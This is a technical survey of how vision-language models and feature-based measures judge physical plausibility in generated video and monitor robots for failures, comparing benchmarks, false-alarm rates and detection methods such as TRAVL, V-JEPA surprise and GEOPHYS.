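On single images, Gemini had the best overall accuracy, at 75.8%, but it missed 44% of the failures. Its false-alarm rate was 4.8%, so a monitor checking ten frames per second would wrongly flag about 29 frames in every minute of safe operation. These would probably come in clusters, so there would be fewer unnecessary stops than flagged frames.

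The pairs were harder to judge than they might seem because only half contained one image with a failure and one without. In a quarter, both images were safe, and the one with more space between the gripper and the object to avoid counted as safer. In the remaining quarter, both showed failures, and a toppled object counted as worse than one the robot was only touching.

Gemini would probably have done better on the pairs by judging each image separately. Based on its single-image accuracy, it would choose correctly in about 76% of the mixed pairs if it guessed whenever it gave both images the same verdict. If it also guessed on all the other pairs, it would score about 63% overall, five percentage points more than it scored by comparing the images directly. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than the same calculation predicts, so direct comparison helped it.

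Gemini caught fewer failures in ten-frame windows than in single images, even though ten frames could in principle show a bottle starting to tip or an arm pushing a carton. Its overall accuracy was 54.7% on windows and 75.8% on single images, but these figures are not comparable because about 68% of the windows contained a failure. Youden's J, which does not depend on the share of failures, fell from 0.52 for single images to 0.30 for windows.

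Factors other than the extra frames may also have contributed. A window counts as a failure even if the contact lasts for one frame, so some windows contained very little evidence. The answer format also changed, from "failure" or "not_failure" for single images to −1 or 1 for windows. Bordes and colleagues had found that Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on IntPhys 2 when it answered with digits rather than words. RoboBrain2.0-32B, an open model built for robotics, labelled most of the single images as failures, including most of the safe ones, but labelled nearly all the windows as safe. The change in format may have affected its threshold for reporting a failure as much as its perception.

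Some errors came from more basic mistakes about what the gripper was holding or near. When asked which object the gripper was holding, if any, Gemini was right 74.2% of the time, and when asked which object was closest to the gripper, it was right 73.0% of the time. GPT-5.5 scored 46.0% and 52.2% on the same questions. A model that cannot tell whether the gripper is holding the soup can or the wine bottle will struggle to judge whether the robot has followed an instruction to avoid the bottle.

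Depth is another difficulty. Tabbara and colleagues also trained a separate program to steer the arm away from forbidden objects using the same two camera views. When it performed badly, it was mainly because the arm and an obstacle overlapped in the outside view and the pictures did not show whether they were touching. A VLM looking at the same pictures would have the same problem. Real cameras would not remove it, though a depth sensor or a second outside camera might.

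### Hazards that require common sense

A judge has to know about poisoning to see the danger in camera footage of a child with a pill in their mouth. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test this kind of knowledge. The first, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), included written questions based on hospital reports of injuries. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo both scored about 90% on these questions.

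Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, added video to the ASIMOV benchmark in version 2.0. They used reports of injuries treated in American emergency departments to create clips with Veo 3, a video-generation model. Each clip lasts 5 to 10 seconds and shows a safe situation becoming dangerous. They removed clips that looked unrealistic or broke the laws of physics, which left 287.

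GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all identified the likely type of injury from written descriptions more than 90% of the time. They were less accurate at recognising risks in video, with a gap of 40% for GPT-5, 27% for Claude and a smaller one for Gemini. Much of the difficulty was therefore in detecting hazards in the footage rather than in judging what is dangerous.

The models also had to give the last moment when a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the average human answer in 56% of the clips. That measure is lenient, because an answer up to half a second after the last useful moment still counts as correct. The human answers also varied, with a standard deviation of up to one second on some clips, so small errors may not mean much.

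ASIMOV-2.0 is a weak test of false alarms because its clips show situations becoming dangerous. A model that labelled every scene dangerous could do well on the question of whether there was a risk of injury, yet raise constant false alarms in a kitchen, where people use knives and hot pans every day without hurting themselves.

Whether an action is safe can also depend on the robot. ASIMOV-2.0 includes a task in which the model is given a generated picture and written limits, such as the heaviest load an arm can lift, and must point to objects that the robot can handle. The models have to estimate hidden properties such as weight from the picture, and they pointed to at least one unsuitable object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Some hazards are not visible at all. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, gives the example of a harmless-sounding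 instruction that overloads a robot arm's joints.

Google's newest robotics VLM may do better than these results suggest. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) announced it on 30 July 2026 as the successor to ER 1.6. It now checks for success and failure using video instead of still images, to catch spills and slips during a task. It outperforms ER 1.6 on tests of following safety instructions and detecting nearby people, and it can halt a humanoid robot when someone comes close and resume once the area is clear. Tabbara and colleagues studied only ER 1.6, so the misses they found may not apply to ER 2.

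Timing errors still limit ER 2's use as an emergency monitor. When asked to find the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was off by 0.96 seconds on average. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels about 48 centimetres in that time. That error could be too large for stopping an arm just before it hits someone, though it would hardly matter when reviewing recordings.

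An overseer can also prevent harm by refusing to start a dangerous action. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands, recognises when a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. The model makes these decisions before the robot moves, so it has more time than it would have to react to a collision.

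### Detectors that read the robot's policy

Instead of watching the video, a monitor can use the internal activity of the robot's policy, which may also show that something is going wrong. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to detect failure from this activity.

At each step, the Hide-and-Seek detector takes the vectors from which the policy computes its next action and outputs a failure score between 0 and 1. For training, people only have to label each run as a success or a failure, without marking when it went wrong. The detector learns to score the most suspicious moment of a failed run higher than that of a successful one. It also finds the sharpest rise in the score during a failed run, treats that as the start of the failure, and learns to score the steps after it higher than those before.

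The researchers set the alarm threshold by running the detector on successful runs left out of its training data. The threshold keeps the false-alarm rate on new successful runs below a chosen limit, as long as the new runs resemble those used to set it. There is no similar guarantee about missed failures. A lower limit means fewer false alarms but later detection. The reported results are averages over limits of 15%, 20% and 25% of successful runs.

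Park and colleagues tested Hide-and-Seek on a real robot arm as well as in simulation. On the real arm, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failed and successful runs) was 96.6% for tasks with cubes and 96.8% for kitchen tasks. On tasks not in its training data, it scored 91.4% and 97.2%.

The only comparison with a VLM was in simulation. At each step, Qwen3-VL-8B received the frames so far and judged whether the robot had failed.

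| Simulated runs | Balanced accuracy | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-Seek | 84.3% | 0.001 seconds |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.2% | 2.343 seconds |

With a delay of 2.3 seconds, this VLM is too slow to stop a moving arm, whatever its accuracy. The accuracy comparison is less conclusive. Qwen3-VL-8B is the same small model that caught no failures in the tests by Tabbara and colleagues, so a stronger VLM might have come closer. A single "failure" verdict at any step also marked the whole run as failed, which may have lowered its accuracy by giving long runs many chances of a false alarm.

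Hide-and-Seek is also limited as a safety monitor because it predicts whether the robot will fail its task, not whether it will do harm. If a robot knocks over a glass but still puts the plate in the cupboard, the run counts as a success, and the detector learns to treat the collision as normal. More generally, Wan and colleagues point out that signals like these take little compute and are available at every step, but they describe the model's own state, which is only indirect evidence of what is happening in the world.

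Internal features can support a safety monitor if the training labels concern safety. Tabbara and colleagues trained a steering program that reads the internal features of a policy called π0.5, estimates whether the next action will lead to a forbidden collision, and substitutes a safer action if so. In a simulated block-moving task, the program cut the share of runs with such a collision from 76% to 46%, but the share in which the robot completed the task fell from 100% to 40%. The researchers derived the labels from exact distances in the simulator because they judged VLMs too unreliable for labelling. Real footage does not include exact distances, so this approach would need another source of labels.

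The program takes about 43 milliseconds per step in its fastest mode, just within the 50 milliseconds that the simulated robot's control system allows. The version used in the main experiments compares many possible actions and takes about 220 milliseconds, too slow for real-time control at that rate.

The table compares these monitors with the distance and contact sensors that many robots already carry.

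| Monitor | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| VLM watching video | Hazards that depend on what things are, such as a child holding a pill | Contact hidden from the camera, excessive force, and events too fast for its response time |
| Detector trained on task outcomes, reading the policy | Early signs that the task will fail | Harm during a successful run |
| Distance or contact sensor with a fixed limit | Closeness or touch, almost at once | Whether the object is fragile, hot or meant to be touched |

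A robot can combine sensors that trigger an emergency stop, a policy detector that checks every step, and a VLM that checks every few seconds for slower hazards, such as a toddler wandering towards the work area. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* shows a similar arrangement, in which separate layers for semantic, physical and operational safety each have a chance to prevent an accident.

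## Training the judge and adding physical measurements

To improve judges of physical plausibility, developers have trained VLMs on labelled violations, asked them better questions, and computed scores directly from the video's visual features. The first two methods still rely on the language model, which loses some of the information from the vision encoder, according to probing experiments. Computing a score directly avoids the language model but doesn't explain the score.

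### Training with tracked motion

In most VLMs, the language model has to work out which patch of one frame matches which patch of the next. *TRAVL* (Motamed, Chen and colleagues, 2025) supplies some of that information by adding two attention layers between the vision encoder and the language model. Attention updates each patch's vector with a weighted mix of other patches' vectors, giving more weight to more relevant patches.

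One layer works within a frame. Each patch can draw on every other patch in the same picture, which should help with duplicated or misshapen objects. The other layer works across time. A tracking program, CoTracker, follows points through the video, and each patch can draw only on patches along the same track. If a ball rolls across a room, the layer connects the patches that show the ball in successive frames and ignores the wall behind it. The new vector for patch i is

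yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

where the sum covers only the patches j on the same track as i, vⱼ is a vector computed from patch j, and the weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1.

Training updates only these attention layers and the connector, leaving the encoder and language model unchanged. The training set has 1,961 real videos and 1,521 generated videos with violations. Motamed and colleagues asked about plausibility for both kinds of video so that the form of a question would not give away the answer.

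They also built a test, ImplausiBench, from 150 real videos. For each one, they gave a video generator the first frame and a caption, and generated new versions until one contained a clear violation. The two videos in each pair share a question with seven options: three plausible descriptions, three implausible ones and "none of the above".

The researchers rewrote the answer options until language models could no longer exploit the wording. Without the videos, GPT-4o answered about 22% of the questions correctly, compared with 14.3% for guessing. On the physics questions in *Impossible Videos*, it scored 51.2% without the videos, compared with 20% for guessing. The wording of the options may therefore account for much of its 76.7% score on the clips in that test that break physical laws.

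The table shows how LLaVA-NeXT, an open VLM, did on ImplausiBench when it only had to judge each video plausible or implausible. "Ordinary fine-tuning" means training on the same data without the new attention layers. The last two columns can be calculated from the two rates.

| LLaVA-NeXT | Flawed clips flagged | Real clips wrongly flagged | J | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0% | 1.3% | 0.09 | 0.94 |
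| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.3% | 54.7% | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| TRAVL | 84.0% | 42.7% | 0.41 | 1.18 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model flag far more clips of both kinds. J rose but d′ did not, which suggests the training mostly lowered the model's threshold for flagging a clip. The original model's d′ is imprecise, though, because it rests on only two false alarms. Adding the attention layers then cut false alarms by 12 percentage points without losing detections, so they improved discrimination. With only one of the two layers, J was 0.35 to 0.38.

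Motamed and colleagues consider the original model's near-perfect score on real clips misleading because the model passes almost every clip. They instead compare TRAVL with ordinary fine-tuning, and that comparison isolates what the attention layers add. But a developer deciding whether to use the trained judge also needs to know that training raised its false-alarm rate from 1.3% to 42.7%. PhyDetEx's fine-tuning, by contrast, improved accuracy on both flawed and real clips.

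Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger general model, did better overall than TRAVL without any of this training. When people checked the models' explanations, Gemini had correctly described 41.3% of the flawed clips and 100% of the real ones, compared with 52.7% and 47.3% for TRAVL. As in several other tests, all the flawed clips were generated and all the physically consistent ones were real, so the look of the footage may have helped any of these models.

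### Checklists and stated expectations

A judge asked only "Is this video physically plausible?" has to decide what to check. *PhyGround* splits the question into 13 physical laws covering solid objects, fluids and optics. The judge rates each clip from 1 to 5 on the two to four laws that apply to it, one law at a time. The prompt for each law includes two or three questions about what is visible in the video.

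The prompts for the video generators also state the expected outcome. For example, "A ball rolls across a table" becomes a prompt in which the ball reaches the edge and falls off. This makes a generator less likely to leave out the fall, which is the event being tested.

The table compares Gemini 3.1 Pro's average scores with people's. In the last column, the model also had to answer each checklist question in writing before giving its score.

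| | People | Gemini, no checklist | Gemini, checklist | Gemini, checklist and written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid objects | 2.95 | 1.76 | 2.29 | 2.65 |
| Fluids | 3.57 | 1.86 | 3.29 | 2.84 |
| Optics | 3.62 | 2.64 | 3.28 | 3.68 |

Without a checklist, Gemini scored much more harshly than people did. The checklist brought its average scores closer to theirs in all three areas. Written answers helped with solid objects and optics but made the fluid scores worse.

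These averages do not show whether the checklist helped Gemini tell good clips from bad ones. A judge that gave every fluid clip 3.57 would match the human average exactly but be useless for screening. *PhyGround* also trained a judge, PhyJudge-9B, on human ratings of clips from seven generators. On clips from an eighth, Veo 3.1, PhyJudge-9B's average scores were within 3.3% of people's, compared with 16.6% for Gemini. These figures also compare averages, so they have the same limitation.

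A checklist also does not prevent errors on single clips. In one Veo 3.1 video, a teapot turns on a stand in front of a mirror. People gave the reflection an average of 4.7, but Gemini gave it 1 and wrote that the reflected spout pointed the wrong way, even though it answered the checklist in writing.

*PhyMetric* (Meng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also tells the judge what should happen. Its test has 1,115 scenes, each with eight yes-or-no questions. For a scene of a knife slicing a tomato, the questions include whether the knife touches the tomato and whether the tomato separates after the cut. Before the judge sees the video, it receives a statement of the physical law involved, the expected order of events and the likely failures. A language model writes this statement from the scene description alone. For each question, the judge then receives frames from around the relevant moment.

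The score is the share of the judge's answers that match the expected ones. With specific questions and no statement, GPT-5.4 scored 73.9%. When the researchers replaced all eight questions with a single general one about plausibility, it scored 49.3%. This drop is weak evidence for Meng and colleagues' conclusion that specific questions are necessary. Half of the expected answers are "yes" and half are "no", so a judge that gives the same reply to the same question eight times will score about 50%, regardless of how good its perception is.

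Agreement with human ratings is a better test, and it shows a much smaller effect. The table gives the rank correlation with those ratings on a subset of 100 scenes.

| | General question | Specific questions | Specific questions and statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

With so few scenes, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.2, so none of these differences is clear. No combination of judge and statement reached a correlation of 0.3. The best evidence that specific questions help still comes from PhysicsLens, where they improved discrimination in most of the VLMs tested.

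### Searching for a better procedure

A judge's performance also depends on its harness, the program that decides which frames to show the VLM, what to ask it, which other tools to run and how to combine the answers. RoboGaze uses a hand-designed harness. *Optimising VLM Harnesses to Localise Errors in Generated Videos* (Yadav, Kurian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write and improve harnesses automatically.

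The language model proposes several programs and runs each on a small random sample of the labelled clips. It compares the reported errors with the human annotations, rewrites the program and tries again. A rewrite replaces the earlier version only if its F1 is higher and it finds at least as many annotated errors. The language model then tests the surviving programs on the other clips and tries to merge those that catch different errors. The VLM inside the harness stays the same throughout the search.

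One of the resulting programs scans the video in short windows, checks it against the prompt, and uses other vision tools to look for suspicious moments. It then merges overlapping reports, narrows their start and end times, and keeps only a few.

With Qwen3.5-9B as the VLM, the automatically designed harnesses reached an average F1 of 0.234 on *SPOTLIGHT*'s generated clips, compared with 0.173 for the best of *SPOTLIGHT*'s own prompting methods. The harnesses reported about four errors per clip, while annotators marked 2.6. These figures imply that the harnesses found roughly 30% of the annotated errors and that about a fifth of their reports were correct.

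Yadav and colleagues kept all clips from one generator, LTX-2, out of the search. F1 on these clips was 0.213, against 0.140 for the best existing method, so most of the improvement carried over. The small drop from 0.234 could reflect more missed errors, more false alarms or both. If the harnesses reported about as many errors per clip as before, their recall on LTX-2 would be a little over a quarter.

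Changing the mix of clips caused a much bigger problem. A harness tuned on *SPOTLIGHT* reported errors in nearly all of the real clips in *Impossible Videos*. *SPOTLIGHT* contains only generated clips, most of them flawed, so the search gave little advantage to programs that sometimes report no errors. A new search on *Impossible Videos* cut the false-alarm rate to 7.5%, about half that of a fine-tuned model. Developers using this method therefore need to include plenty of clips without errors in the labelled set.

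### Prediction error as surprise

Violation-of-expectation tests suggest a way to judge video without asking a question at all. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, measured how badly V-JEPA predicted what came next in a clip. The calculation has five steps:

1. The encoder turns a few frames, the context, into vectors.
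2. A second network, the predictor, uses them to predict the vectors for the frames that follow.
3. The encoder processes the frames that actually follow.
4. The program adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual vectors. The total is the surprise at that moment.
5. The program moves forward two frames and repeats the process.

If the prediction is (2, 5) and the actual vector is (3, 1), the surprise is |2 − 3| + |5 − 1| = 5. In practice, the vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but the arithmetic is the same.

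The program then takes either the average or the maximum over the whole clip. The average works better for comparing two matched clips because anything else that is hard to predict, such as an object entering the picture, affects both equally. The maximum works better for a single clip because a busy but ordinary scene can have a high average, while a violation tends to cause one sharp peak.

On the original IntPhys, a simpler test than IntPhys 2, V-JEPA's prediction error was higher for the impossible clip in 98% of pairs. The model had been trained only on ordinary video, not on the test. Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored close to chance when asked to pick the impossible clip in each pair.

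Judging clips one at a time was harder. For object permanence, the published statistics imply an AUC of about 0.66 with average surprise and 0.86 with maximum surprise, assuming the scores are normally distributed. The near-perfect result therefore depends partly on having a matched clip to compare against, which an overseer seldom has.

The original IntPhys benchmark also covers only permanence, continuity and constant shape. On GRASP, which tests more principles, V-JEPA averaged 66%. It did very well on support but no better than untrained networks on solidity and collisions. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the low frame rate or the rarity of such interactions in the training videos.

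The newer V-JEPA 2 scored only 57.5% on IntPhys 2, even in its best run. One likely reason is that these models process only a few seconds of video at a time, and objects in IntPhys 2 stay hidden for longer than in earlier tests. If a ball disappears behind a wall and the frames that showed it are no longer in the context, the predictor has no information indicating that the ball should reappear. Punzo and colleagues' attentive probe got much better results from V-JEPA 2's vectors, so the surprise score may also discard useful information.

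### The geometry of image features

*GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) describes a still simpler measurement, which uses an image encoder instead of a language model or video model. The researchers pass each frame through the encoder and average its patch vectors into a single vector, zₜ for frame t. The successive vectors trace a path, which the researchers hypothesize is smoother for possible events than for impossible ones.

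The step from one frame to the next is vₜ = zₜ₊₁ − zₜ. Its length is the speed, sₜ = |vₜ|. The turning angle between two successive steps is

θₜ = arccos[(vₜ · vₜ₊₁) / (sₜ sₜ₊₁)]

The angle is 0° if the path continues straight and 180° if it reverses direction. These quantities describe movement among the encoder's vectors, not the movement of objects in the scene.

Suppose that each vector has only two numbers and each clip has four frames:

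| | Smooth clip | Irregular clip |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) | (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (2, 3) |
| Speeds | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 3 |
| Turning angles | 0°, 0° | 0°, 90° |
| Standard deviation of speed | 0 | 0.94 |
| Average turning angle | 0° | 45° |

GEOPHYS would rate the irregular clip as less plausible. It also uses the variation in turning angle, the size of changes in vₜ, and how well a simple linear formula predicts the next vector. For each encoder, it uses whichever of the five signals works best. Of the four encoders, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from unlabelled still images, while CORnet-S and VOneNet imitate parts of the primate visual system.

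The encoders picked the impossible clip 78% to 81% of the time on LikePhys, a set of 650 simulated pairs, each with one possible and one impossible clip. Accuracy varied greatly between types of scene. For running taps, DINOv3 was right in 97% of pairs and VOneNet in 19%, so VOneNet's path was usually more irregular for the normal tap than for the impossible one. A real glass that shatters would also produce an abrupt change in the vectors, so irregular change is not always a violation.

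### What the 93.3% score measures

The results on IntPhys 2 look much better when Internò and colleagues combine the encoders.

| Method | Pairs correct on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 58.8% |
| DINOv3 | 60.5% |
| CORnet-S | 61.1% |
| VOneNet | 61.7% |
| Majority vote | 77.5% |
| "OR" rule | 93.3% |

According to *GEOPHYS*, the OR rule follows whichever encoder is most confident about a pair. But that rule could score 93.3% only if the most confident encoder were almost always right. If four encoders were each right 60% of the time, made independent errors and had normally distributed confidence, the rule would score about 68%.

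The figure fits a different rule, which counts a pair as correct if at least one encoder got it right. If four independent encoders were each right on 60% of pairs, all four would be wrong on 0.4⁴ = 2.6% of pairs, so at least one would be right on about 97%. Results on smaller tests also fit this rule. On four pairs from a study of materials, the encoders got two, none, two and three right, and the OR rule got all four. This is an inference from the published numbers. If it is correct, no one could use the rule to judge new clips, because it requires the answer key.

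The majority vote raises a similar question. Four independent encoders, each 60% accurate, would tie on about 35% of pairs. Their vote would score about 65% if a coin decided the ties, and 82% if every tie counted as correct. The reported 77.5% is closer to the second figure. *GEOPHYS* also breaks the results down by difficulty, and the majority vote scores between 68.8% and 69.6% at every level. An overall score cannot be higher than the highest score at any level, so the overall and per-level figures must come from different calculations.

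The comparison with other models also needs care because the tasks differed. *GEOPHYS* compares its results with Bordes and colleagues' scores for VLMs, which judged one clip at a time, while GEOPHYS received both clips of a pair and only had to identify the worse one.

AUC better reflects how the measure would work with a single threshold for all clips. On IntPhys 2, the individual encoders had AUCs of 0.57 to 0.61, the majority vote 0.71 and the OR rule 0.82. An AUC of 0.82 would be useful for screening, but four independent detectors this weak should reach only about 0.7 together. The OR rule's AUC may therefore have the same problem as the 93.3% figure.

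The measure also has two built-in blind spots, one of which is the direction of time. A clip played backwards traces the same path in the opposite direction, so it has the same speeds and turning angles in reverse order. In the example above, the irregular clip's speeds would become 3, 1 and 1, with the same standard deviation. Internò and colleagues acknowledge that GEOPHYS therefore can't tell a glass falling and breaking from fragments jumping up and forming a glass.

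The other is memory. Each image vector describes only what is visible in its own frame, so the path contains no lasting record of a hidden object. Internò and colleagues compared the signal from CORnet-S with human brain activity during clips in which objects pass behind a screen. Both signals changed when the wrong number of objects came out, but while the objects were hidden, the brain signal stayed high and the CORnet-S signal fell almost to zero.

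### Choosing among generated clips

A measurement too weak to flag single clips can still help a generator. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces WMReward, which uses V-JEPA 2 to measure how surprising a clip is. The generator makes several clips from the same prompt, and the method keeps the one with the lowest surprise. Surprise is 1 − cos(predicted, actual), averaged over the clip. Each value is 0 when the predicted and actual vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

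Both WMReward and GEOPHYS measure the benefit with PhysicsIQ, a test in which a generator continues a video of a real event, such as a row of dominoes starting to fall. The score depends on how closely the generated continuation matches the real one in where, when and how much movement occurs. A score of 100% means the generated clip matches the real one as closely as a second real recording would. A physically possible outcome can therefore score badly if it differs from what happened in the real video.

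Internò and colleagues compared several ways to choose from the same 16 clips per scene, all generated by MAGI-1 24B. The last column is an automatic measure of how much movement the chosen clips contain.

| Method of choosing | PhysicsIQ score | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 50.0% | 0.096 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 50.5% | 0.076 |
| Qwen3-VL | 55.9% | 0.071 |
| WMReward | 62.3% | 0.040 |
| GEOPHYS | 64.5% | 0.040 |
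| Best clip, chosen with the real video | 72.9% | 0.066 |

Selecting by either measurement yielded better clips than selecting with the two small VLMs. Yuan and colleagues found the same for WMReward in their test of MAGI-1. Selecting by surprise raised the score from 55.2% to 60.3%, while selecting with Qwen3-VL lowered it slightly, to 54.4%. The starting scores differ between the two studies, so the gains are not directly comparable.

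GEOPHYS's small lead over WMReward is less certain. Its 64.5% comes from the OR rule, and if the researchers chose the best encoder for each scene after seeing the scores, no one could repeat that on new clips. *GEOPHYS* also reports results for three other generators, whose overlap scores without selection are identical to three decimal places. This is very unlikely for three different models, so the MAGI-1 24B results are safer to use.

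Human viewers also noticed an improvement, though a smaller one. Yuan and colleagues combined selection with guidance, which uses the surprise score to steer the generator while it makes each clip. Among viewers who had a preference, 54.9% found the resulting MAGI-1 clips more physically plausible than the ordinary ones on PhysicsIQ, and 59.3% did for clips generated from text alone. Guidance makes each clip take about five times as long to generate, and selection requires generating several candidates.

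The movement column suggests that these measures could mislead a developer, because both methods tend to favour clips in which little happens. Such clips are easy to predict and have smooth paths. Internò and colleagues interpret the drop in movement as the removal of spurious motion. That is probably part of the explanation, because the clips closest to the real videos also move less than average. But WMReward and GEOPHYS selected clips with even less movement, which suggests that they may have rejected some genuine motion too.

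Neither measure takes the prompt into account. When Yuan and colleagues used surprise to choose among MAGI-1 clips generated from text, a VLM evaluator passed more of them on physics (32.8%, up from 25.0%) but fewer on following the prompt (45.3%, down from 54.4%). In the human study, which also used guidance, viewers saw almost no difference in how well the clips followed their prompts, so the evaluator's results may overstate the loss. A developer could guard against this loss by first having a VLM reject clips that leave out the requested event, then using surprise to choose among the rest.

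Surprise is also a poor guide to hidden properties such as weight and friction. Yuan and colleagues report that V-JEPA 2 captures these only to a limited extent, so it may not help a developer choose between a clip in which a heavy box resists a push and one in which it slides as if empty.

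## Whether judges and generators share blind spots

A generator trained on ordinary video may make a cup vanish, and a judge trained on the same kind of video may not flag the error. If both fail on the same kinds of events, the judge will be least reliable on the most common errors in the clips it reviews. "Shared blind spots" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

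| Claim | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weakness | Generators make the most errors on the kinds of event where judges miss the most. | Both do badly with hidden objects. |
| Generator-specific misses | A judge misses one generator's errors more often than equally visible errors of the same kind from elsewhere. | A judge notices objects that vanish abruptly, but one generator makes them fade over ten frames. |
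| Same-maker favouritism | A judge overrates generators from its own maker compared with other generators. | Gemini overrates clips from Veo, which Google also makes. |

If a judge misses hidden objects in every generator's clips, the weakness affects all the generators and doesn't favour any of them. But a judge that scores one company's video higher because of how it looks could rank generators unfairly, even if its grasp of physics were good.

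### How much an overlap costs

Suppose a share gᵢ of a generator's errors falls into category i, and the judge misses a share mᵢ of the errors in that category. The overall miss rate is

M = Σᵢ gᵢmᵢ

The same judge can miss almost twice the share of one generator's errors as of another's. For example, a judge might miss 80% of errors involving hidden objects and 10% of those involving visible collisions. If 70% of a generator's errors involve hidden objects and 30% involve collisions, the judge misses 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59% of them. With an even split it would miss 45%, and with 30% hidden-object errors and 70% collision errors it would miss 31%.

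The formula needs miss rates that hold for the generator being judged. Suppose a developer measured the 80% and 10% miss rates on staged violations, but the judge misses 90% and 30% of this generator's errors in the same two categories. The true overall miss rate is then 72%. The extra misses would be specific to this generator, and category averages from another test cannot reveal them.

A rough version of this calculation is possible with the errors that Chinchure and colleagues collected. Gemini 2.5 Pro fully matched 12.6% of the annotated errors, while the simple average of its match rates for the six error types was 11.6%. For Qwen3-VL-8B, asked about each type separately, the figures were 13.3% and 12.4%. The generators' actual mix of errors was therefore slightly easier for both judges than an even mix would have been, whereas shared weaknesses would have made it harder. But about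 28% of the errors were failures to follow the prompt, which both judges matched more often than any other type, so judges and generators could still share weaknesses on purely physical errors.

### Why one might expect an overlap

The argument that judges and generators share blind spots has three premises. Generators and VLMs learn from similar footage, much of it from the internet. That footage contains very few physical violations. And a model can do well in training by learning what scenes usually look like, without learning how objects move and interact. If all three premises are true, a generator will produce impossible events that look ordinary, and a judge will accept them because they look ordinary.

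Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for generators' errors. Training rewards a generator for reconstructing appearance, not for obeying physical constraints. Internet video also contains many common motions and cinematic edits, but few clean interactions that would reveal those constraints.

However, training on similar footage does not necessarily give VLMs and generators similar weaknesses. A VLM learns to connect pictures with text, mostly from still images, and can also draw on written physics, while a generator learns to produce video. It is also hard to know how similar the footage is, because some developers do not disclose even the size of their training sets.

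The shortage of recorded violations is not decisive either. V-JEPA was trained only on ordinary video, yet its prediction error was almost always higher for the impossible clip in pairs from the original IntPhys. A model can therefore register a violation without having seen anything like it. The shortage probably matters more for VLMs, which have to turn any such signal into a verdict, but developers can add labelled violations to the training data, as they did for PhyDetEx.

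The premise about appearance has more support. On *Video-HOCA*, the largest Qwen3.5 model did nearly as well without seeing the frames in order, although the look of generated footage may have helped it. The result does not show how a model would perform if motion were the only clue.

A separate objection is that checking a video may be easier than generating one. Internò and colleagues compare this to mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. A generator has to get every moment right. If it has an independent 5% chance of an error in each half-second, only 36% of its ten-second clips will be error-free. A judge can reject a flawed clip after finding one error.

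But a judge must also pass physically consistent clips, which means avoiding false alarms throughout each clip. With an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in each half-second, it would wrongly flag 64% of consistent ten-second clips. For people, checking a clip is clearly easier than generating one, since most could spot a vanishing cup but not animate one. Whether this holds for a VLM depends on the model, but it can hold for other software. V-JEPA 2's prediction error, for example, helped pick better clips from MAGI-1's output.

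### What generators find likely

Researchers can also test whether a generator itself assigns a lower likelihood to impossible events than to possible ones. *LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) did this for twelve open generators, all diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from video by predicting the random noise added to real clips during training. Its predictions tend to be more accurate for clips that resemble its training data, so a low error suggests that the model assigns a clip a high likelihood.

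The test works as follows:

1. A simulator renders a possible and an impossible clip of the same scene, with the same objects, lighting and camera.
2. Software adds the same noise to both clips, at ten different strengths.
3. The generator predicts the noise, and the squared errors are averaged for each clip.
4. The generator gets the pair wrong if its average error for the possible clip is at least as high as for the impossible one.

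A generator that guessed would get 50% of the pairs wrong. The twelve generators got between 43.6% (Hunyuan T2V) and 60.8% (AnimateDiff) wrong.

Within these averages, the models had strong preferences in both directions. Wan 2.1 14B was wrong on only 13.3% of the pendulum pairs but 64.0% of the river pairs. CogVideoX-5B was wrong on 81.4% of the waving-cloth pairs, so it usually favoured the impossible clip. Yuan and colleagues suggest that some impossible events are visually simpler and therefore easier to model.

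They also had people rate 120 clips from each generator for physical consistency, and compared the rankings with those of automatic judges, including the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. This lets readers compare the weaknesses of generators and a judge on the same kinds of scene. The table gives six of the twelve kinds. The last column is Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the judge ranks the generators exactly as people do, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

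| Scene | Generators' average error | Lowest and highest error | Qwen2.5-VL's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waving cloth | 66% | 23%, 84% | −0.15 |
| Impact on a pyramid | 59% | 19%, 84% | 0.14 |
| Dropped ball | 53% | 38%, 67% | 0.59 |
| River | 51% | 40%, 78% | 0.27 |
| Moving shadow | 45% | 30%, 62% | −0.34 |
| Orbiting shadow | 39% | 17%, 75% | 0.45 |

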